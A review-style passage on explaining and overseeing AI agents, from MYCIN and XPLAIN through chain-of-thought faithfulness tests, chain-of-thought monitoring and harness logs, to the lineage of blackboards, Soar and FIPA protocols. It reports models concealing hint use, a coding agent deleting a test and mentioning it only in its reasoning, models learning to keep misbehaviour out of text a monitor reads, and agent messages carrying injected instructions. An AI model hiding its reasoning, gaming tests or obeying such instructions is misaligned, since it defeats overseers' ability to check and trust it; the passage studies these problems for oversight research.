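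The rules also hid the strategy behind a diagnosis. One of them checked whether the patient had meningitis, whether it was bacterial, and whether the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The order of these conditions makes no logical difference, but in practice the first ones moved the consultation from general questions to specific ones, and the age condition prevented MYCIN from asking about a child's drinking. As in XCON, nothing in the rule marked these different purposes. Sometimes there was no strategy to explain, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them.

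Doctors often could not supply the missing reasons either. When Clancey's team asked them to justify rules they believed and followed, they often answered slowly and tentatively. Clancey also noticed that a false explanation can be useful. Students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by imagining the bacteria eating the glucose, although research had discredited this account.

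Clancey responded with NEOMYCIN, a reorganised MYCIN that kept medical facts separate from strategy. One of its strategic rules was to pursue any unusual causes of the disease under consideration. Because the rule did not name a disease, the program could apply it to many and cite it as the reason for a question. Separating the two kinds of knowledge took many hours of consultation with the original authors. Clancey had labelled his printout of MYCIN's rules "What Mycin Knows", and later wrote that he should have labelled it as the team's representations of what three doctors knew.

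In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) found the same gap in an MIT program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. The program could translate its code into English. For example, it reported that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 when the patient's calcium was above 10. This was accurate, but a doctor would want to know why calcium matters. Swartout compares such a program to someone who follows a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

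XPLAIN was a program that wrote the adviser from a set of medical facts and a set of general methods, and recorded its reasons as it did so. Two of the facts were that digitalis and low potassium each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, and that this can lead to a dangerous rhythm. One method was to check for any finding that worsens a drug's dangerous effects and reduce the dose if it is present. XPLAIN matched this method to the facts to write a step that checks potassium, and recorded how it derived the step. It used this record to answer doctors who asked why the adviser needed the potassium level.

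XPLAIN's method can be applied to rules in a harness, where a program can derive each check from a stated policy and keep the derivation. Amazon's report does part of this by linking formal rules to sentences in a policy. A handwritten comment beside a rule is less reliable because, as Swartout warned, people can change the code and forget to update the comment. The method fails inside a language model because training adjusts the parameters without deriving them from stated principles, so there is no derivation to keep.

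### Hints that models use but do not mention

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer or act. It resembles MYCIN's trace, but the model produces it in the same way as any other text, and much of the computation behind the answer takes place in activations that nobody can read. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports what led to the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. The later version, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), sets conditions that a chain of thought must meet to count as an explanation. One is that each step must affect the answer, so a step explains nothing if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged.

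The best-known test of faithfulness plants a hint. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to another option. If the model switches to that option, the hint has probably influenced it, and the tester checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges this:

$$\text{faithfulness rate}=\frac{\text{switches where the model acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

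In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with six kinds of hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better. The kind of hint also made a large difference:

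| Content of the hint | Switches where the model acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

These rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. The rates also depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's main judge required the reasoning to depend on the hint, while a looser method, which accepted most mentions of the hint's key words, raised the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. The models seem to have nearly always mentioned the professor,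 but often without presenting the professor's opinion as their reason. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the changes in answers may have had other causes.

The models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers, by a rough keyword count. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its answers. Similarly, the coding agent that deleted a test mentioned the deletion only in its reasoning. Someone investigating an agent should therefore read its reasoning as well as its report, if the provider makes the reasoning available.

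Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. Any short text has to leave out most of what happens in a network. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. This is a reasonable defence of what a chain of thought includes. MYCIN's answers were incomplete too, since each WHY displayed a single rule, but a doctor could repeat the command until nothing was missing. Someone reading a chain of thought can ask the model for more, but the reply is just more text from the same model. If the chain of thought leaves out what decided the answer, it has failed to explain that answer.

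### Planted errors and other tests

Another way to test a chain of thought is to change it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. If the answer depends on the written steps, the error should often make the answer wrong.

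With Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024, this happened in 3.9% of cases for school mathematics, 22.3% for a test of general knowledge and 40.9% for harder reasoning tasks. Differences in the type of error introduced do not explain the increase. When Jia and Mu changed only numbers, the rate was still 3.9% in school mathematics but 64.5% in multistep arithmetic from the harder set. They conclude that the model's answers depend on the written steps in hard tasks but not in easy ones.

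"Decorative" may be too strong, because a model can also recover by noticing the error, which requires it to use the text. Jia and Mu had a language model judge whether each recovery came from noticing the error or ignoring it. The share attributed to ignoring it ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the judge's instructions. Two people who checked a sample mostly leaned towards the higher figure. A small reasoning model in the same study carried fewer errors through to its answers, so the percentages probably don't apply to current agents. The finding still matters for agents because a false tool result in the context resembles a planted error, and a model is most likely to follow it on tasks it finds hard.

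Models also produce unfaithful reasoning when nobody plants anything. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model could answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" and give reasons each time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research showing that some models keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

A correct answer is little evidence that the chain of thought behind it is valid or faithful. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models often reached correct answers to school mathematics problems through invalid steps, and did so more often on harder problems. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (November 2026) reported that unfaithfulness at the final answer rose with the model's uncertainty for every model and dataset it tested (correlations of 0.33 to 0.80), but found no consistent link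 between unfaithfulness and whether the answer was right.

The chain of thought fails as an explanation of why a language model gave an answer, because the model need not reach its answer through the steps it writes. MYCIN's interpreter, by contrast, could reach a conclusion only by applying the rules it displayed.

### When the model needs the written steps

A monitor that reads a chain of thought can catch misbehaviour without a complete explanation, as long as the text contains enough signs of the misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why the text often might. Developers train reasoning models to write at length before they answer, and reward them mainly for the result. Text that helps the model reach a good result can therefore become part of the computation, like the notes a person makes during a long calculation.

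METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) is the strongest evidence for this. METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B math problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. A correct answer therefore almost certainly came from the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002.

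In 21,272 runs, the clue was too hard for the model to use without writing anything down. METR found only three of these runs where the model plausibly neither showed how it worked out the clue nor mentioned using one. This standard is more lenient than the one in the hint tests. If a model did the clue's arithmetic in its chain of thought but claimed the numbers had come to it in a dream, METR counted the reasoning as faithful.

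METR then gave OpenAI's o3 each problem, chain of thought and answer, without the clue, and asked whether the model that wrote the answer had used one. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly reported no clue use in 96.2% of those without. It did almost as well when the clue was easy and the model had not mentioned it, probably because the answer did not follow from the written reasoning.

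A false-alarm rate of 3.8% is still a problem when misbehaviour is rare. If misbehaviour occurs in one run out of 1,000, then among 100,000 runs this detector would catch 99 of the 100 bad ones and flag about 3,800 good ones. Only about one alarm in 39 would be real. That is acceptable if a second check is quick, but a person could not read all the flagged runs carefully.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score whether a person could follow a model's written reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly on hard tasks. The measure covers ordinary behaviour, and the researchers recommend separate tests for models that try to evade a monitor.

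Training can remove the signs that a monitor needs. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reviews several cases. When developers penalised bad reasoning during training, models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that looked harmless. Penalising particular words led a model to express the same reasoning in code. Models trained only on documents describing a monitor learned to leave their misbehaviour out of the text. Developers who use chains of thought for monitoring should therefore avoid training models to make their reasoning look good.

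Some of the damage may be reversible if the developer notices it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) deliberately made models harder to monitor, for example by training them to compress their reasoning or to satisfy a monitor. Further training substantially restored their monitorability, and it also helped monitors predict the behaviour of models that had not been degraded.

A change of architecture could be harder to reverse. A looped model runs its activations through the same layers several times before producing a token, so it can do more work without writing anything. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a September 2026 Fortune report that safety experts feared the reported architecture of OpenAI's Astra model would make models harder to control. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis from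 the same month titled "Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought". METR's result depends on the clue being too hard for the model to use without writing. A clue that was too hard for Claude Sonnet 3.7 may be easy for a newer model, so testers have to repeat the measurement for each new model.

Monitoring a chain of thought is useful as long as the misbehaviour requires written reasoning and training has not taught the model to hide that reasoning. If the text contains a plan to deceive the user, somebody should investigate. The absence of such a plan is weaker evidence that the model is behaving well, especially for an action simple enough to choose without writing.

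### What the harness can explain

A harness can keep a record much closer to MYCIN's history tree by logging each tool call, rule and permission as it is used. Swartout pointed out that explanations taken from a program's code and execution trace stay consistent with what the program does. The same is true of this log, provided ordinary code writes it.

Suppose the rule on transfers outside the user's family makes an agent ask before it pays 500 euros to the new employee called Bob, and the user refuses. An investigator might ask four questions:

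| Question | Source of the answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the payment not go through? | The log of the call, the rule and the refusal | MYCIN's method transfers |
| Why does the rule exist? | The policy from which someone derived it | XPLAIN's method transfers if the harness keeps the derivation |
| Why did the model propose the payment? | Its chain of thought | Fails as an explanation, because other causes may be missing |
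| Was the model trying to deceive the user? | A monitor that reads the chain of thought | Useful evidence, but a clean result proves little |

The investigator can trace the decision further back, as a doctor did with MYCIN's HOW command. If the log shows that the rule applied because Bob was not in the family list, the next step is to find out who wrote the list. If a language model classified Bob as not family, the log accurately records that classification, but the classification may be wrong. MYCIN's explanations had the same limit whenever they traced a conclusion back to something the doctor had typed.

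The log covers only what passes through the harness. A script that the agent runs in a shell may make a payment that appears in the log only as "ran script". Like a monitor, the log has to be kept where the agent can't tamper with it.

A complete log can help the investigator find out what influenced the model, even though it does not contain the model's motive. If the harness saved the full context, the investigator can restore it, remove one item and run the model again with the tools disconnected. Suppose the agent had read an email about an unpaid invoice just before it proposed the payment. If it proposes the payment in 18 of 20 runs with the email and in 1 of 20 without it, the email almost certainly contributed. The hint tests use the same kind of comparison, which works whether or not the model mentions the email. The investigator needs the same version of the model, so they have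 to do the runs before the provider withdraws it.

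## Judging whether a new technique is an old one

A harness log that traces a refused payment back to a rule works much like MYCIN's history tree. The log's builders may have copied the older design, arrived at it independently, or built something different that only looks similar. If the mechanism is the same, the history tree's known guarantees and faults also apply to the log, but it is a mistake to rely on those guarantees when only the name is the same.

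### A test for claims of rediscovery

To test such a claim, answer four questions about the old mechanism and then about the new one:

1. What state does it use?
2. What triggers it?
3. What does it then do, and does the rest of the system have to comply?
4. What persists afterwards?

For example, Alenezi matches a BDI agent's intentions with a language-model agent's "adopted plans and tool calls". A tool call ends when it returns, but an intention persists until a commitment strategy releases it, so the answers to the fourth question differ. An adopted plan could match an intention, but only if something in the harness keeps the agent to the plan.

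If the answers match, the next question is how the new system got the mechanism. Fan and Lan distinguish four relations. In documented lineage, the developers name the older architecture and connect it to the mechanism. In structural migration, the new system implements similar state and a similar control step. In functional approximation, the new system solves the same control problem with a different organisation. In structural convergence, the parts and connections look alike, but there is no evidence that anyone transferred them. Migration and convergence are hard to tell apart because both depend on similar structure.

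*Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) is a good example of how to document a technique's origins. It traces its checks on tool calls to Schneider's work on monitors, and its idea of an agent to BDI and earlier agent languages. It then identifies its own addition, an explicit link in the program between each permitted action and the agent responsible for it.

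Fan and Lan's other scale, the five-step one for depth, looks like this when applied to an agent's intentions:

| Depth | What the new system has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A similar idea or label | The documentation mentions intentions |
| 1 | A function with a similar role | A command sets an intention |
| 2 | Explicit state and parts | The harness stores the intention in a record |
| 3 | A trigger that carries out the control action | The harness stops the agent when the condition for dropping the intention holds |
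| 4 | A control rule that changes with experience | The results of past runs change that condition |

The two scales are independent. Developers can cite BDI and use little more than its name, or reach the deepest level without having heard of it.

### The 2026 review

Fan and Lan compared ten older architectures, including Soar and BDI, with eight general frameworks for building agents and 42 more specialised systems. Of the 19 comparisons in their detailed list, only one, between BDI and its language-model hybrids, counts as documented lineage. Four are structural migrations, 13 are functional approximations and one is a structural convergence. Nine comparisons reach the deepest level, nine the level below, and one stops at stored state.

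They conclude that recent systems have rebuilt many of the older mechanisms separately, but seldom in the combinations that made them work. They first listed six combinations as missing, then found one of them in a system called GraSP, which uses past success to decide whether to rely on stored skills, checks each step, attempts limited repairs, and replans if the repairs fail. A claim that nobody has rebuilt an old design can therefore be as unreliable as a claim that somebody has.

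These counts describe a chosen sample as of July 26, 2026, not the whole field. Each depth comes from the best example found, so it doesn't show what most agents do. One person assigned the codes, and a second had yet to check them. At least one pair is coded inconsistently. The rules use AIOS, which schedules agents' work much as an operating system does, and EPIC, an older model of human perception and movement, as their example of structural convergence, but the detailed list codes the pair as a functional approximation.

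### Shared message stores and the Hearsay-II blackboard

Hearsay-II was a speech-understanding program that researchers at Carnegie Mellon built in the 1970s. It stored possible interpretations of a spoken sentence on a blackboard, a shared store with levels for sounds, syllables, words and phrases. If one module proposed the word "Lisbon" from some syllables, a grammar module could then predict the next word, and another module could check that prediction against the recording. Several modules were often ready to run at once, so a scheduler picked the most promising one to run next.

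People now use "blackboard" more loosely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a blackboard as a data structure that all agents can read and write, typically a shared dictionary, database or document. *ARIADNE* (2026), which describes a system for writing competition programs, distinguishes a blackboard from simple shared memory because a blackboard accumulates hypotheses and partial results. Fan and Lan also require scheduling to depend on those partial results. The two frameworks they examined, AutoGen and AgentScope, share messages but have no such scheduler, so this comparison covers only stored state.

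Their six search topics did not include blackboards, and they missed at least two systems that cite the older work. Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, built a system that finds the right files for a data question. Its main agent posts requests, and helper agents that each know some of the files decide whether to answer. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, put all the agents' messages on one board. A language model reads the board and decides which agents act next.

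| System | State | Trigger | Action | What persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-II | Guesses at several levels | A change on the blackboard | The scheduler picks a module | The partial solution |
| Simple message store | Messages | A new message | The program passes it on | The messages |
| Salemi and colleagues | Requests for help | A new request | Each helper decides whether to answer | Answers that only the main agent can read |
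| Han and Zhang | Messages from all agents | The start of a round | A language model picks the agents | Messages that a "cleaner" agent has not removed |

Both systems have a documented lineage, but only Han and Zhang's has the central mechanism, in which the state of the partial solution determines which agent works next. Salemi and colleagues deliberately keep helpers from seeing each other's answers, so the helpers can't build on them as Hearsay-II's modules did. This also helps with control, because a mistaken or malicious answer can't directly mislead the other helpers.

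Salemi and colleagues report a relative improvement of 13% to 57% in successful answers over the best alternative. This supports letting helpers volunteer, but it is not evidence for Hearsay-II's scheduler. Han and Zhang's results show that citing a successful old design does not guarantee its benefits. Their system averaged 81.7% on six tests, compared with 80.1% for Qwen, one of its two models, reasoning step by step alone. When every agent used the other model, Llama, the system did worse on mathematics than Llama alone, scoring 58.4% against 62.2% on one test.

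### Retries and Soar's impasses

Suppose a Soar agent has found two flights to Lisbon and its rules don't favour either. This is called an impasse, and Soar records its type, which here is a tie. It then creates a substate, a smaller problem whose goal is to break the tie. There, it might compare the prices. The result, a preference for the cheaper flight, returns to the original problem. Soar then saves a new rule containing the conditions that the result depended on, such as the prices but not the airline's name.

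A coding agent that tries again after a failed command does something less specific. Its state is an error message in the context, and often only the text persists. Its action is whatever command the model writes next.

The triggers also differ. An impasse arises before an action, when the program's knowledge doesn't determine which option to choose, whereas a retry follows a failed action. A language model never has a tie in this sense, because the program running it always selects a next token, however close the alternatives are. KnowNo, a robot planner from 2023 that asks a person for help when several options remain plausible, has a trigger much closer to Soar's. Fan and Lan compare KnowNo with a different architecture because they classify it by its use of uncertainty.

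Some recent systems have rebuilt other parts of the mechanism. PALADIN classifies a tool's error and looks up a suitable recovery, which Fan and Lan code as a functional approximation. Shepherd can return to an earlier state and try a different branch without destroying the original record, which Fan and Lan code as a structural migration. Reflexion stores written lessons from failed attempts. None of the systems they reviewed combines a typed impasse, a protected substate, a typed result and a saved rule with safe conditions.

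Without these protections, a recovery can cause harm that a count of successful retries would miss. An agent might get past a rejected upload by forcing it, then save the lesson "force the upload if it fails". In another project, following that lesson could overwrite a colleague's work. Soar's developers reported in 1986 that some of its saved rules were also too general. But they could inspect a rule's conditions, whereas a sentence in a language model's memory may have no stated conditions.

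### Agent protocols, KQML and FIPA

Two protocols now connect many language-model agents. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents could give each other tasks. Researchers had been designing languages for agents to communicate with each other since the early 1990s, first KQML and then FIPA-ACL, named after a standards body founded in 1996.

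Both older languages drew on speech-act theory, which treats an utterance as an action such as informing or requesting. Every message had a label for its type, called a performative, and FIPA gave each type a formal meaning. If agent *i* informs agent *j* of *p*, the definition is, slightly simplified,

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{precondition:}\quad & B_i\,p\ \land\ \neg B_i B_j\,p\\
\text{intended effect:}\quad & B_j\,p
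\end{aligned}$$

where *B* means "believes". The sender must believe *p* and must not think that the receiver already believes it. Munindar Singh objected in the 1990s that nobody can check another agent's private beliefs, so nobody can determine whether it is using the language correctly. The objection applies even more strongly to language models, which don't store beliefs as separate data.

MCP does not closely match either language. An agent calls a tool with arguments and receives a result, which is closer to an ordinary remote procedure call, where one program runs a function on another computer. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares such tools with "artifacts", shared objects that agent researchers designed in the 2000s for agents to use. But an artifact kept a state that several agents could observe, while most tools are only functions to call.

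A2A has more in common with FIPA. An agent publishes an Agent Card describing its abilities, and another agent can send it a task and follow the task's status until it is complete. *LAP* (2026), which proposes a protocol for laboratory instruments, calls FIPA's contract net a direct conceptual ancestor of this process. In a contract net, a manager announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the winner does the work and reports back. A2A has the reporting but not the announcement or bidding. *LAP* was also written later, by other people, so it does not count as documented lineage for A2A. The volunteering agents in Salemi and colleagues' system are closer to the bidding part of a contract net, although its developers call the system a blackboard.

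The clearest match is the directory of services. FIPA platforms had a central one, and the MCP Registry, which listed over 3,000 tool servers by early 2026, works on the same principle. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) also explains why FIPA never spread across the open web. Its standards were complex and fitted badly with the web's simple requests, and even agents that followed them needed extra agreements to work together.

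*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that the new protocols share one of FIPA's main faults because they standardise a message's format but not its meaning. FIPA messages could name an ontology, a formal vocabulary, but the standard had no way to reconcile two different ones. An A2A message can be valid even if its receiver misreads a 600-euro limit as applying to the flight alone. A language model will guess the sender's meaning correctly far more often than a FIPA agent could have, but the protocol won't detect a wrong guess.

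The new protocols also lack a safeguard that performatives could provide. An older program could treat the content of an "inform" message only as information, even if it contained the words "send me the customer file", whereas a language model may act on them. Someone who connects agents through A2A should therefore treat replies as untrusted text and have the harness check any action that follows. Returning to FIPA would not be the obvious solution, since *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025), itself a paper from multi-agent research, calls FIPA's approach "long outdated".

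### Whether "agentic AI" is a new name for old work

Botti objects to "agentic AI" as a relabelling of older work and considers "multiagentic" a needless substitute for "multi-agent". By 1995, researchers had defined an agent by its ability to act without supervision, respond to changes, pursue goals and deal with other agents. For example, Botti cites an IBM article about an "agentic" system that saves energy in a house by coordinating separate agents for the thermostat, lights and appliances. In the 1990s, researchers would have called this a multi-agent system. Botti worries that developers who don't recognise the older concept won't find its literature and will repeat its mistakes.

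Petrova and colleagues give the best reply, arguing that the main obstacle for the older systems was that individual agents lacked the general reasoning ability to do anything valuable enough to justify complex standards. Bădică and colleagues similarly write that engineers are "building a new kind of wheel". Botti accepts much of this, and notes that a language model can interpret an arbitrary instruction and break it into steps, whereas an older BDI agent had only a fixed library of plans.

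The reply explains why agents became popular in the 2020s, but it doesn't show that their designs are new. Petrova and colleagues' history also gives reasons unrelated to the agents' abilities, such as FIPA's poor fit with the web and the effort of labelling web pages for machines. The older work on control also becomes more relevant as agents become more competent, because they can do more damage.

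A paper can honestly use the old terms without claiming the old results. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), for example, uses them to label parts of a system and states that it does not rely on the theorems they were designed to support.

### Suggestive names

Drew McDermott (not the John McDermott who wrote XCON) warned about such labels in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead, to see whether its author could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. A "reflection" module that only asks a model to reread its answer would look much less impressive if it were called G0034. But the warning applies equally to "belief" and "intention" in BDI, so showing that a new system deserves the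 old names achieves little.

The best answer to McDermott is that a suggestive name can be a useful hypothesis. Botti cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued in 1971 that we can often predict a complex system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. "Intention" also has a testable meaning when it comes with a commitment strategy, because anyone can check whether the program drops the goal only under the conditions the strategy states.

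Language models complicate McDermott's test. Renaming a procedure in an older program left its behaviour unchanged, but models solved fewer planning problems when Corrêa and colleagues replaced meaningful names with arbitrary ones. Anyone applying the test to a language-model agent should therefore rename the parts in the description that people read, not in the prompt.

### The Bitter Lesson

Even a faithful revival of an old technique may waste effort. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their systems, see early gains, and then lose to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. His examples include chess, Go and speech recognition, the task Hearsay-II was built for. In the 1970s, Hearsay-II did worse than Harpy, a program from the same university that searched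 one large precompiled network. But Harpy's network also contained human knowledge of grammar and pronunciation, so the result is not a clean comparison of the two approaches.

Recent experience with agents supports Sutton's argument. GPT-5 caught up with a strong classical planner, and a newer model made Anthropic's context resets unnecessary. Han and Zhang's fixed roles, such as planner and critic, may become unnecessary too.

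However, Sutton's argument is about making a system capable, and many controls have a different purpose. A rule that a person must approve refunds over 100 dollars records a decision by the shop's owner rather than teaching the agent how to give refunds. If the owner never disclosed that decision, a better model could not work it out from more data. A reference monitor also remains useful as the agent improves, because it is meant to make trusting the agent unnecessary.

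One way to apply the lesson is to ask whether a structure would still be needed if the model were excellent at the task. A hand-written method for dividing up the work probably wouldn't be needed, but a spending limit would be, unless its owner decided to trust the agent with more money. A learned supervisor is harder to classify, because a better model may need less correction but its mistakes can be harder to recognise.

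### How the fields lost touch

The separation between artificial intelligence and control engineering began with the name "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy and three colleagues used in their 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. McCarthy later wrote that he chose the term partly to avoid association with cybernetics. He thought its focus on analogue feedback was misguided, and he didn't want to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Researchers in the new field concentrated on symbols and search, while feedback remained mainly the work of control engineers.

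Expert systems lost much of their commercial appeal in the late 1980s. Many ran on specialised computers called Lisp machines, whose market collapsed in 1987 as cheaper general-purpose workstations caught up. Companies had also learned how much upkeep large rule sets needed. Rule programs survived in banks and insurance companies, often under the name "business rules", but "expert system" became an unattractive label for new research. Work on checking rules continued into the 1990s, but by then fewer people in artificial intelligence had a reason to read it.

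Agent researchers formed their own community. Botti lists three meetings that merged into one conference, AAMAS, in 2002. Petrova and colleagues found that research on multi-agent systems, machine-readable web data and language-model agents appears in largely separate venues, which made a complete keyword search difficult. Much of the current work also appears first as software or company announcements, which seldom include references.

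They measured how often computer-science publications used each field's terms:

| Search terms | Peak year | Publications per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| "FIPA ACL" or "agent communication language" | 2003 | 43.6 |
| "semantic web service" | 2008 | 142.5 |
| "agentic AI" | 2026 (January to May) | 806.6 |

These figures count publications, not citations, and "agentic AI" is a much broader term than "FIPA ACL", so they exaggerate the difference in size. The dates are more informative. Someone who began working on agents in 2023 did so two decades after research on agent communication languages peaked.

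Fan and Lan found documented lineage in one of 19 comparisons. This is the closest of these figures to a citation rate, but it is probably too low because they missed both blackboard systems. Some recent work on protocols acknowledges its predecessors. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) cites KQML, FIPA and Singh, and *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (2026) places its protocol in the same family. To check whether a mechanism is new, developers can also search for what it does under older names. For a system in which agents volunteer for posted tasks, those names include "contract net" and "blackboard".
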